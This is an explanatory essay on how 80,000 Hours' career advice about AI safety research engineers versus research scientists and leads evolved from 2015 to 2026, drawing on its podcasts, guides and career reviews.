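# 80,000 Hours' changing advice on engineering and research roles in AI safety

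## What is the difference between an engineer and a researcher in AI safety?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It publishes career reviews, which assess career paths and explain how to enter them, and runs a podcast of long interviews, a job board and a one-to-one advising service. By early 2026, 80,000 Hours counted more than 10 million website readers and over 7,500 people advised individually. It is part of the effective altruism community, gets most of its money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and has ranked the transition to powerful AI as its top problem since 2016.

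80,000 Hours has long recommended careers in AI safety technical research, the scientific and engineering work that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work uses machine learning (ML), in which programmers build systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Research teams in the field tend to hire research engineers, who mainly build and run experiments, and research scientists, who mainly choose questions and lead projects. Research scientists usually have a PhD and research engineers often don't, so becoming a scientist can add years of training for a student or programmer.

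### Four kinds of skill

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put questions about the two jobs to a pair of engineers. Catherine Olsson worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and Daniel Ziegler worked on the safety team at OpenAI. Olsson described a research scientist as someone with more experience of leading projects or picking research questions, and a research engineer as someone who concentrates on implementation, such as making a system run at larger scale. Near the end of the conversation she gave a division that she thought more useful than any job title, into four kinds of skill:

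- Ordinary software engineering, such as building the simulated environments in which AI systems train, or a dashboard on which researchers can follow their experiments.
- ML implementation, which means turning an idea for an algorithm into working code, or finding out why the code doesn't produce the expected results.
- ML research direction, which means choosing the problems and approaches most likely to be worth pursuing.
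- ML theory, such as proving a limit on how well a system can learn under given assumptions about its data.

According to Olsson, a research engineer does a lot of the second and some of the first and third. A research scientist is more likely to be strong in the last two. The right mixture also depends on the project. For example, proving an impossibility theorem takes a great deal of theory, but making a training system run faster probably takes none.

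Adam Gleave (2020), then a PhD candidate at Berkeley, used almost the same four categories in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* and judged how hard each is to acquire. He thought that strong software engineers can typically learn ML implementation, though the style of work takes some getting used to, while research direction and theory tend to take much longer and are learned by working with experienced researchers in a PhD programme or an industrial lab. If Gleave is right, a programmer will usually reach the engineer's job sooner than the scientist's.

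The jobs still overlap heavily. Ziegler estimated that "maybe 75%" of an ML researcher's work is the same kind of work an ML engineer does: implementing models, running experiments on them, tuning them and fixing bugs. A research scientist also keeps up with the literature and comes up with ideas about where to go next. Ziegler attributed the overlap to ML being a very empirical field at the time.

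The 75% figure was also a rough guess by one engineer, about four months into the job, on a team of around six. Jan Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, had described a different division of work earlier that year in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He spent a lot of his working day reading papers, sitting in meetings, planning what to work on next, and talking to research engineers about implementation. DeepMind's engineers did much of the building and tuning, which freed researchers to think about conceptual questions. A researcher had to be able to code but didn't necessarily end up coding much. The overlap therefore seems to have been larger on Ziegler's team than on Leike's, which makes 75% a poor guide to other employers. The figure is also a share of tasks rather than of value. The remaining quarter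 includes deciding what to test, and a bad decision about that can waste the rest of the work.

Leike also disagreed with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, about how people can tell whether research suits them. By Leike's account, Amodei suggested quickly implementing models from recent papers and seeing whether it was fun and the results came out right. Leike put more weight on whether someone gets obsessed with questions that nobody can answer yet, and can explain a new idea clearly to people who don't understand it. Both tests are reasonable, but Amodei's mostly measures skill at implementing ML models, and someone could pass it with no talent for choosing a research direction.

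Job titles only roughly reflect this difference. Olsson told Wiblin that a person's title is often just an approximation of their strengths when they arrive. No rule at Google Brain restricted which tasks she could take on, and she had spent part of the year on a project she devised herself. Ziegler was mostly implementing research scientists' ideas, but he often decided for himself which experiment to run next. Wiblin had heard people debate whether it was more valuable to get someone into OpenAI as a scientist or as an engineer, and he wondered whether the question was confused. Olsson answered that it comes down to the skills each title implies. 80,000 Hours has since adopted other labels. Its current career review, *AI safety technical research*, divides people into research leads and research contributors.

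### Four claims about a role

"AI safety needs engineers" can mean several things, and someone choosing a career should want to know which. It may mean that engineers are the bottleneck, so that adding more of them would increase output at a given time more than adding anything else. It may be about impact, which is how much a person in the role does to make AI safer, or about replaceability, which is how much of that person's contribution the next-best hire would have made anyway. Or it may be about ease of entry, which is how likely a suitable newcomer is to get the job, and how quickly.

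An invented example helps to separate these. Suppose a research team has two leads, who propose ideas, and three engineers, who test them. Each lead proposes six testable ideas a year and each engineer can test two. The team then has twelve ideas and the capacity to test six. With L leads and E engineers, the number of tests it completes in a year is

min(6L, 2E),

that is, whichever is smaller, the supply of ideas or the capacity to test them. A fourth engineer raises the total from six to eight. A third lead leaves it at six, because the new ideas only join the queue. If the team has seven engineers, the order reverses: they could test fourteen ideas but have only twelve, so an eighth engineer adds nothing and a third lead adds two tests.

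| Engineers (with two leads) | Tests a year | Gain from one more engineer | Gain from one more lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

With six engineers, neither hire would help alone, but one of each would add two tests. Only the number of engineers on the team changes between the first row and the last, while everyone's ability stays the same. A claim about a bottleneck therefore applies to a particular team at a particular time, and a round of hiring can make it false.

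This arithmetic treats every idea as equally good. When ideas differ in quality, the hire that relieves the bottleneck may not be the one that adds the most value. Suppose the team again has three engineers, but the third lead has much better research taste, meaning skill at judging which questions are worth pursuing, so that each of this lead's ideas is worth three of the old ones. The team can drop its old list and test the six new ideas instead. It still completes six tests a year, but they are worth three times as much, whereas a fourth engineer working through the old list would have raised the value by only a third. Two people can therefore disagree about what a field needs because one counts experiments and would hire the engineer, while the other counts useful findings and would hire the lead.

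How replaceable an engineer is depends on who else applied. Wiblin asked Ziegler whether, without him, OpenAI would have hired someone significantly worse, someone only marginally worse, or no one. In the invented team, a fourth engineer adds two tests a year if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, but only half a test if the runner-up could have managed one and a half. Engineers can be the bottleneck in both cases, because a team might have a dozen good applicants and only enough money to hire one.

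Roles that are badly needed can still be hard to enter. In its current review, 80,000 Hours describes a strong need for skilled researchers and engineers but warns that jobs are difficult to get because there is a shortage of managers. Research management is an even clearer example. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which drew on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the MATS training programme for AI safety researchers, listed it as a substantial bottleneck. It explained that these posts can be hard to fill because they require some familiarity with the research as well as interpersonal skills and management experience. Those requirements also rule out recent graduates.

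### The PhD route before November 2018

80,000 Hours was writing about this career well before it interviewed Olsson and Ziegler, and its advice gave the PhD a prominent place from the start. The summary of *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), its first review of the field, called a PhD "a natural next step" that people could sometimes skip. As a sign of fit for technical work, the review asked whether the reader was in, or could realistically do well in, a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. Wiblin used a similar test in an overview of AI risk from about 2017, but added that such a background wasn't necessary. Both passages use the PhD largely as a measure of ability, which is a weaker claim than saying that employers demand one.

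In *Machine Learning PhDs*, a career review that 80,000 Hours published in June 2017, Richard Batty recommended machine learning as one of the best PhD subjects for people with a quantitative background who wanted to do good. He wrote that anyone aiming at ML research positions, in universities or companies, would need the degree, but that a master's was enough for most other industry jobs, including those at firms such as Google. For work that wasn't pure research, a PhD was no advantage and probably not worth the time. It usually took five or six years in the United States and about four in Britain, and a student who dropped out would lose most of the value.

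Batty's line between research and non-research jobs left no obvious place for a research engineer on a safety team, who works on research all day without being a research scientist. On safety work in particular the review was less definite: it called the PhD excellent preparation and sent readers to a separate profile for whether they needed one. The evidence also leaned one way. 80,000 Hours labelled the review a "shallow investigation" and based most of it on conversations with people who had done ML PhDs or were doing them. (The review now also mentions two people who left their PhDs and quickly found ML engineering jobs. That passage is a later addition and wasn't part of the 2017 advice.)

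Leike stated the position most exactly in March 2018. He said employers usually required a PhD for researcher jobs. Exceptions included Google Brain's residency, a training post that gave similar experience, and some students who left a PhD midway for an industry lab. A PhD was "not strictly required" for research engineering, but applicants had to be really good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the research. Leike still urged people to do the PhD if they could, because the field was "most talent constrained" for people with that background. DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more people with an ML PhD or equivalent experience but couldn't find enough who were also excited about safety.

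That was first-hand evidence from an employer that the role was hard to fill, but it didn't show that one more scientist would add more than one more engineer, or that people could become scientists quickly. Leike said that competition for PhD places was extreme, partly because so many senior academics had left for industry that few remained to supervise students. He also said that the degree was "not actually the thing we care about", only a package of skills that researchers need. Wiblin told him that 80,000 Hours was often a little reluctant to recommend PhDs to people who weren't sure they wanted to work in the area, because the commitment was so large.

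A PhD was the default for would-be research scientists, and nearly a requirement, but engineers didn't need one. Listeners could learn this from Leike, though he spent only a few sentences on the engineering route. Engineers also got less guidance than research scientists. By November 2018, Wiblin was saying that 80,000 Hours had covered the PhD path at length, and that people were much less clear about how to get into a useful research role without finishing a PhD.

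## What did the 2018 podcast and guide say about the need for engineers?

On 2 November 2018, 80,000 Hours tried to fill that gap with the interview of Olsson and Ziegler and Olsson's accompanying step-by-step guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). In their introduction to the episode, Wiblin and Harris compared the six weeks Ziegler had spent preparing for his OpenAI interview with the six years his PhD might have taken. They wrote that if others could do the same, new people could get into useful ML roles much faster.

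### Ziegler's route to OpenAI

Ziegler studied computer science at MIT, where he researched formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as it should. He had almost no machine learning experience when Stanford accepted him for a PhD in it, and he went on leave after two weeks. He had realised he would need to catch up a lot before he could do useful research, and he had no ideas of his own for safety work that he expected to make a big difference. He also had a medical scare during those weeks, which turned out to be a false alarm.

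Ziegler took a couple of months off, and in January 2018 he decided to try for a job as a research engineer. He asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score. Ziegler then worked on it full time for about six weeks with a housemate.

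They read 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. This took 40 to 60 hours in total, so they spent most of the six weeks writing code. They reimplemented a handful of algorithms from scratch, including DQN, which learns to predict the future score from each possible action, and PPO, which adjusts the program's behaviour directly but only in small steps. They tested each algorithm first on easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on harder ones, such as Atari games. Each algorithm took between two and ten days.

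They spent much of that time debugging. Their version of PPO performed far worse than the one OpenAI had published, and the largest part of the difference came from small details in how OpenAI's code prepared the images from the game. They lost another week because a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, silently failed to pass on part of the learning signal. Olsson explained that bugs like this are so frustrating for ordinary programmers because they can step through most software until something goes wrong, but when a learning system produces a bad number, there may be no single line that caused it.

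Ziegler applied to OpenAI and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose safety research is more mathematical. Both offered him a job, and he started at OpenAI in May, about four months after deciding to look for this kind of work.

The comparison with a six-year PhD is a bit misleading. Ziegler spent the six weeks preparing for one interview, and he already had a strong computer science background and some research experience. A PhD also involves several years of research, and Ziegler said he would have hoped to do useful safety work during his. It would also have prepared him for a job as a research scientist, which the six weeks didn't.

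### What the guide asked for

Some engineering jobs on safety teams required no machine learning experience at all. According to 80,000 Hours' guide, people might be ready to apply for these straight away if they had:

- a bachelor's degree in computer science or another technical subject, or comparable experience;
- software engineering skills good enough to pass an interview at Google;
- an interest in working on AI safety;
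- usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

Research engineering jobs had the same requirements and also called for experience implementing and debugging ML algorithms. Olsson thought a good software engineer could get this in a few months. She advised readers to learn the basics, then choose a subfield a particular lab worked on, read a few dozen of the subfield's main papers and reimplement a few of its standard algorithms. She expected this stage to take at least 200 hours of focused work. It didn't have to involve original research or relate to safety.

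Ziegler's own preparation was longer than that. Six weeks at 40 hours a week is 240 hours, and in some weeks he and his housemate worked 12 hours a day. Someone with a full-time job who can spare ten hours a week would need about five months to reach even the minimum. Olsson based the figure on people who had already taken this path, so it probably leaves out most of those who put in the hours and then gave up or couldn't find a job.

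The guide listed openings at six employers: OpenAI, MIRI, DeepMind, Google AI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Ought, a small organisation that experimented with splitting hard questions into easier ones. Olsson warned that these positions would eventually be filled, and advised readers who couldn't get one to look for a job where they could gain relevant experience and move into safety later.

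### Why some problems were ready for engineers

Olsson based her case for engineers on how far different parts of the field had developed. She borrowed the idea of a paradigm from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. A research area has a paradigm when it has a set of questions, a set of tools, and a community that agrees that applying those tools to those questions counts as progress. People can then contribute without having to work out for themselves what the problem is.

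Olsson illustrated this with her own team's area, adversarial examples. These are inputs altered very slightly, such as an image with tiny changes to its pixels, so that an AI system misclassifies them. By 2018 many researchers were inventing new attacks and new defences against them. Olsson thought a research engineer or early-stage PhD student could join in straight away if they knew TensorFlow and could follow the papers. OpenAI's safety team also had work for people with no ML background, and had just advertised for a general software engineer. The tasks Ziegler mentioned were building a website to collect training data from people, making experiments run faster, and keeping track of them.

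Other safety problems had no paradigm yet, and Olsson said that nobody could "just throw a software engineer on" them because they needed very productive researchers to open them up. She later added that humanity doesn't know how to do this reliably. She also thought that the paradigm for adversarial examples was beginning to show weaknesses and that the field would need a better one, since few real attackers would bother to change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount.

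This is a good argument that more engineers would have been useful in 2018, but it doesn't show that they were more valuable than researchers. Engineers could work on adversarial examples because researchers had already turned a vague worry about unreliable systems into a series of experiments. If nobody did the same for the remaining problems, engineers would eventually run short of work. Without ranking the two, Olsson said that people who can devise new research agendas and people who can push existing ones forward are valuable in different ways, and that the mix a problem needs changes as it matures.

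Wiblin also asked what fraction of software developers could move into jobs like theirs. Olsson said she would "go out on a limb and say most". She thought the main barrier was finding the time to retrain, and that machine learning was frustrating but "not that hard".

Her estimate was an off-the-cuff guess about who could learn the work, and is weak evidence of who would get hired. Her own guide set a higher bar, passing an interview at Google, which most software developers probably couldn't do. Ziegler said that candidates for research engineering jobs at OpenAI had to write a lot of TensorFlow code in the interview and talk knowledgeably about machine learning.

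A year later, *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) gave a much more cautious estimate than "most". Carey was a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours. He thought that someone interested in AI who had been an engineer at Google for a couple of years had a fair chance of becoming a research engineer at a top industry lab. Someone with a couple of years at a less prestigious company had a fair chance at a top academic lab. Ziegler read this advice and agreed.

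### How scarce were engineers?

The best evidence of a shortage came from Ziegler's own team. He was its first research engineer. When he was interviewed, a second had just started and a third was due the following week. The team planned to keep hiring as quickly as it could find good people. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least the next half year or so.

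He also said that taking over implementation work from Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the team's senior researchers, had given them more time to think about how their methods for aligning AI systems should work. He said the team could also build prototypes and run experiments faster.

If the team really was hiring every good engineer it could find, it was short of suitable people, and another good applicant would have added to the team without taking someone else's place. That's fairly strong evidence of a bottleneck, but only for one small team, and Ziegler was judging his own value while his employer was recruiting. He expected engineers to become easier to replace as the team grew and drew more applicants, and said it might raise its hiring standards if recruitment went well. Neither speaker gave figures for other employers, such as those whose leaders had answered 80,000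 Hours' October 2018 survey.

When Wiblin asked about replaceability, Ziegler said that people who could contribute their own research agenda were probably even harder to replace than engineers. He expected the shortage of such people to last, with room for them "for a long time", but thought the shortage of engineers might ease. Someone who read only the episode's introduction could easily miss this and conclude that engineers were the field's main shortage.

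Olsson's team at Google Brain had a different problem, a shortage of mentoring. She said the team could have done much more, but the people who were already good at the work were spending as much time as they wanted on advising and training others. Hiring another inexperienced engineer would have done little to help and might have made the shortage worse, since someone would have had to train them. Olsson was trying to become a mentor herself as quickly as she could.

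She also brought up management without being asked. She said many research teams needed people who were both technically competent and good at managing, and she had the impression from Amodei that OpenAI could use more help running projects. Ziegler agreed that this would be essential now that his team was growing.

So the two speakers described at least four shortages, and a six-week course of papers and coding would help with only one of them. The interview also gives little evidence that engineers have a large impact soon after arriving. Ziegler thought his work at OpenAI was already really valuable. But Olsson, who had been an engineer at OpenAI and then Google Brain for about two years, said she didn't think her technical output had had that much impact yet. She saw it as necessary for having a substantial impact later, and she warned listeners not to feel they had to be useful immediately.

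### Could other people do the same?

Wiblin liked the idea of filling OpenAI with new research engineers every six weeks, and asked whether others could make the move as fast as Ziegler had. Ziegler found it hard to say because he didn't think many people had tried, but his default guess was that it would take somewhat longer. His own knowledge had been "pretty shaky" at the end of the six weeks, and he had only skated over some ML basics in his interviews. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the underlying concepts and mathematics.

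Both also had advantages that many listeners would lack. Ziegler could afford to spend months without a job, had a housemate to work with every day, and got a reading list from the head of the team he wanted to join. Olsson had spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience before leaving with a master's degree. She knew Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, slightly from MIT, and wrote to ask whether he had any jobs. He happened to be hiring software engineers, and she got the job after a trial project, building a piece of software in her afternoons and evenings. She said that luck had played a huge part, and that if she had left her PhD in a different year, OpenAI wouldn't have been hiring so quickly.

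80,000 Hours had only a partial answer for people who couldn't support themselves while retraining. It suggested they apply to the Effective Altruism Grants programme, which wasn't open at the time. If people couldn't take time off, Olsson advised them to learn machine learning in their current job, for example by asking their manager to let them spend a fifth of their time on it. Carey advised people not to quit their job unless they could easily get another one.

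Ziegler knew a couple of people who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and decided not to carry on. They were smart and good software engineers, but they found machine learning too much of a pain. One of them went to work for MIRI instead. These cases suggest that personal fit matters a lot even among people with the ability. They also suggest that spending a few days on Amodei's test of reproducing papers, which Ziegler also recommended, could save someone months.

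All of this evidence comes from a handful of people, most of whom succeeded. Wiblin noticed this problem and said he would really want to know how things had gone for everyone who had tried the same strategy. Ziegler's housemate did the same reading and much of the same coding, but the guide doesn't say whether the housemate applied for a job.

### What Olsson and Ziegler did next

Both speakers told Wiblin that they wanted to do more research of their own. Ziegler hoped to develop his own ideas and agenda. Olsson wanted to combine technical skill with a sense of which research directions were promising, and to move into management. Their later careers provide a little evidence about whether engineers can go on to do their own research.

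Less than a year after the episode, Ziegler was joint first author of an OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text and trained a model to predict their choices. They then used PPO, one of the algorithms Ziegler had practised on, to train a version of the language model GPT-2 to write text that the first model would rate highly. When the goal was a style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive writing, 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries, because the trained models mostly copied whole sentences. The paper extended a project that the safety team had already begun when Ziegler was implementing other people's ideas, so it's weak evidence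 that he had started choosing the research questions.

By 2022 he was leading a team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried to build a filter that would stop a story-writing model from ever adding an injury to a story. They had people look for injuries the filter missed, then trained it on those examples. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The filter got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but it became no more reliable on ordinary text. He also explained how he would define the task differently next time and which simpler tasks his team had moved on to. This is clearly a research lead's work, although Christiano proposed the project, according to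 the paper's acknowledgements. Ziegler went on to lead research on AI agents at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and has since left, according to METR's staff page.

Olsson moved to Anthropic, another AI company. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how language models use text they have already read. An induction head is a part of the model that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The researchers argued that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. They had strong evidence for this in small, simplified models but only correlations in large ones. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Olsson did most of the work, with mentoring from Chris Olah, who had first noticed the pattern in training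 that the project set out to explain and had connected it to learning from context.

This supports the claim that an engineer can move into research. 80,000 Hours chose both people before any of these papers existed, so it can't have picked them for how things turned out. But they are only two people, and both had done research before they became engineers and already wanted to do more. In the 2022 projects, a more experienced researcher supplied the original idea. Ziegler got into OpenAI within months of deciding to try, but neither he nor Olsson published research they had led until more than three years after the podcast. Olsson did hers with the kind of mentoring that had been scarce on her team in 2018.

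## How did the career reviews weigh engineers against research leads?

In October 2021, 80,000 Hours published *AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021), which ranked research lead roles above engineering. Todd told readers to aim for a job at one of the top research centres and eventually to become a research lead. He divided technical jobs into research, where people direct the programme, and engineering, where they build the systems and do the analysis. He called engineering "a good alternative" for people who didn't want to become research scientists.

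Todd said the field had plenty of funding and mainly needed more people capable of using it, which could mean engineers or research leads. He didn't claim that engineers were scarce. His main reasons for wanting engineers who cared about safety were that they would understand the research goals and so prioritise better, be more motivated, and shift their teams' culture towards safety.

The usual first step was a PhD in machine learning at a good school. Todd thought research jobs at DeepMind and in universities made up a large fraction of the best positions and would probably require one. Engineers could take a master's degree or train in industry instead. But none of the three people he gave as examples, Olsson, Ziegler and Chris Olah, had finished a PhD, and Olah didn't have an undergraduate degree either.

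The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the review is dated 23 November 2021, but it links to an "AI safety starter pack" that didn't appear until 28 March 2022. 80,000 Hours was therefore still recommending the PhD route after it began reporting a shortage of engineers.

### Jones's case for engineers

*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) made the argument behind that report and appeared on the same day as the Forum copy. In it, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that the company would always like more researchers, but that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work. He said several other safety organisations had told him the same.

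Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was capable enough that it might already have some of the problems people expected in future AI systems, so researchers could run experiments where they had previously only made predictions. Those experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

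Jones also thought the distinction between the two jobs was disappearing. Researchers used to write a quick prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up, but by 2021 even the prototype took serious engineering. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting the code that lets its computers communicate.

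Jones suggested that would-be applicants ask whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in it. This is a high bar, and an ordinary programmer who was persuaded by his argument could still have little chance of a job. When a reader objected that most people at effective altruism meetups already seemed to be software engineers, Jones replied that many didn't know about the need, that few had experience with numerical or distributed systems, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers".

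In February 2022, 80,000 Hours took up the argument in a new review of software engineering as a career. It reported a shortage of engineers in cutting-edge AI safety research, and said the experts it had spoken to expected this to remain a key bottleneck for many years. It now thought that engineers without machine learning experience could move into safety more easily than it had believed. That month it also added a note to *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, Olsson's 2018 guide, saying that the need for software engineers "seems even greater today".

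These sources are less independent than they look. The note cites Jones as its example, and the software review acknowledges his comments and repeats his test. Jones was also recruiting for Anthropic. In a message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list (2021), he called his post "a long-form pitch for the role". He was well placed to know what the company lacked, and a company has little reason to advertise for people it doesn't need. But most of the detailed evidence came from one employer.

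### What would a 10% gain be worth?

The software review also cited Olah, who led Anthropic's research on how neural networks work internally. He had argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Anthropic's systems researcher could easily make the company at least 10% more efficient. 80,000 Hours concluded that even an engineer earning a seven-figure salary might do more good by working on safety than by donating.

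Suppose an organisation spends $40 million a year, $24 million of it on computing. If one engineer makes the whole organisation 10% more efficient, it gets $44 million worth of work for its $40 million. After paying the engineer $500,000, it has gained $3.5 million, which easily beats a donation of $1 million. The result changes a lot if the engineer improves only the computing, or if the runner-up for the job could have achieved a gain of 8%:

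| What the engineer improves | Gain if the post would have stayed empty | Gain if the runner-up would have achieved 8% |
|---|---|---|
| The whole budget | $3.5 million | $0.8 million |
| Computing only | $1.9 million | $0.48 million |

(The salary drops out of the last column because the organisation would have paid the runner-up as well.)

So 80,000 Hours' conclusion follows if good engineers are so scarce that the job would otherwise stay empty. If a nearly equal candidate would take the job, the $1 million donation is worth more. The extra work also has to be useful for safety. Anthropic builds the kind of AI systems whose risks it studies, and some of the extra work might speed up their development. 80,000 Hours warned that engineers could accidentally increase the risks by speeding up AI development in general.

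Olah's figure doesn't show whether engineers matter more than leads, either. In the same organisation, a lead who moved $10 million from one project to another twice as valuable would add $10 million worth of work. The organisation also can't expect each further systems engineer to add another 10%, since the first will presumably fix the worst inefficiencies.

### An engineer's doubts

An experienced software engineer in Japan, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum around early 2023, had heard that demand for engineers in AI safety had increased dramatically. After about 15 hours of reading, the engineer had more questions than before. Job descriptions listed much the same skills even when the organisations had very different approaches, and hardly any engineers had written about their daily work. The engineer also couldn't tell whether anyone needed web development skills or would hire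 someone outside the United States. The alternative was to become financially independent in three to five years and then work independently on AI policy.

A research engineer who had recently joined DeepMind's alignment team replied that engineers who could train and run large models efficiently were in especially high demand. But the engineer said the field had more money and interested researchers than it could manage. If 100 qualified people wanted to join a team, it could perhaps take on a handful a year "without imploding". The others would have to start an organisation, work alone or look for another team. Jones, who worked at another company, had described a shortage of excellent engineers. Both accounts can be true, because a company may be eager to hire the few engineers who need little supervision but unable to take the many who need more.

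### Leads and contributors

80,000 Hours replaced Todd's review with Benjamin Hilton's *AI safety technical research career review*, first published on 18 June 2023. Hilton dropped the division between researchers and engineers, and instead distinguished research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set direction, from research contributors, who concentrate on carrying out the research.

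Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice for alignment researchers, had already divided the field into research leads, who typically have a PhD, and research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose and need less research experience. Shah reviewed Hilton's article before publication, and Hilton based much of it on a step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, whom he thanked for his help. The distinction therefore probably reached 80,000 Hours through one or both of them, with "helper" becoming "contributor" along the way.

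The new terms don't exactly match the old ones. Many contributors to experimental research are engineers, but a scientist with a PhD who works on someone else's project is also a contributor. An engineer who starts choosing projects becomes a lead. Hilton noted that the boundary between leads and contributors was increasingly blurry at some large labs, much as Jones had said of researchers and engineers.

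Hilton ranked the two roles more openly than Todd had, writing, "We think that research lead roles are probably higher-impact in general." He didn't give a separate argument for this, though one follows fairly naturally from his definitions, since a lead's choice of projects affects the whole team's work.

Hilton immediately qualified the ranking by saying that impact in any of these roles probably depends mainly on personal fit. The ranking compares averages, so it is little help to an excellent programmer with mediocre research taste, who would probably do more good as a contributor. It is more useful to someone who could plausibly do either job well.

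The two roles also differed in how quickly people could enter them. Hilton thought strong software engineers could apply for experimental contributor jobs "right now", even without a machine learning background. Someone who could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD was on track to become a research lead. The vast majority of leads had a PhD, but people could also start as contributors and work their way up. Theoretical research offered few contributor jobs outside universities, so the quicker route led mostly to experimental work.

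Hilton's review also described a shortage of managers, which Todd hadn't mentioned. This shortage can exist alongside a strong need for researchers and engineers if teams have useful work for more people but nobody to supervise them. It somewhat supports Hilton's ranking, because he defined a lead as someone who manages a team, and a new lead might make room for several contributors. But the support is limited, since someone can be good at choosing research questions and bad at managing people.

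### What changed by August 2026

80,000 Hours' archive shows an update to the review in August 2024, and the page has had smaller edits since. The version stored in August 2026 differs from the 2023 copy mainly in its description of the field:

- "Labs" have mostly become "companies", and "Recommended organisations" have become "Key organisations".
- ARC Evals has become METR, and the list includes the UK government's AI Security Institute, which didn't exist in June 2023.
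- OpenAI has a "preparedness team" where it previously had a "safety team", and a recommendation of Leike's blog posts on alignment has gone. In 2023 he was one of the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team.
- Hilton's estimate that around 300 people were working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI is now explicitly an estimate from 2022. (His 90% confidence interval ran from 76 to 536 full-time workers.)

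The advice itself hardly changed. 80,000 Hours still thinks lead roles are probably higher-impact, puts personal fit first, blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting jobs, and tells strong software engineers that they could apply now. It also still thinks it "plausible" that hugely transformative AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s, which doesn't fit well with what its co-founder was saying by then.

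### The advice of 2026

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 7 May 2026, when Todd's new career guide was about to come out. Some of the best forecasters Todd knew had told him that AI had about a 10% chance of beginning to automate AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd thought many people at the leading companies agreed with Clark.

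Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and advised people to weigh the urgency against their career stage. A new graduate has much less influence today than a senior government official, so they have more to gain from waiting and building skills.

Todd said that more technical researchers "would still be great" but that people had too often assumed the field needed nothing else. Organisations had told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people in operations, and he also named communications and policy. He thought people could get into these kinds of jobs in just a couple of months. He expected skills that complement AI to become more valuable, and said that engineers who review AI-written code, for example, were busier than ever.

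He recommended *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a guide by Matt Beard, one of 80,000 Hours' advisers. Beard tells readers to:

- spend a couple of dozen hours on basic reading and form their own views about the main problems;
- test their fit with small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings;
- apply for fellowships and jobs, perhaps with a quarter of their applications going to "dream" jobs and half to their main target;
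- talk to people in the field, and publish their work so that employers can see it.

Beard thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. His estimate covers a different range of jobs from Ziegler's promise of six weeks. It includes policy, operations and communications, and he says most jobs don't require the ability to build a language model. He expects research-heavy roles to need more specialised knowledge, and warns that some readers may first need a year in a job outside the field to build skills. His evidence is that almost everyone he had advised who found work in AI safety had followed the steps he recommends, which doesn't show how many people followed them without finding work.

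In another 2026 review, 80,000 Hours treated management and operations as a separate career path. It expects philanthropists to try to spend tens of billions of dollars on making AI go well, and knows of a safety nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 in a year. Such growth requires chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiters and programme managers, and 80,000 Hours says senior jobs of this kind are the hardest for organisations to fill. One expert told it that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people want the job.

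Research managers are the most relevant of these roles to the older debate. They plan and oversee projects, set goals and review papers. The research lead Hilton described did all of this and also chose the research direction. If organisations can split the job, a good manager could free a lead to think about research questions, just as Ziegler's coding had freed Christiano and Irving.

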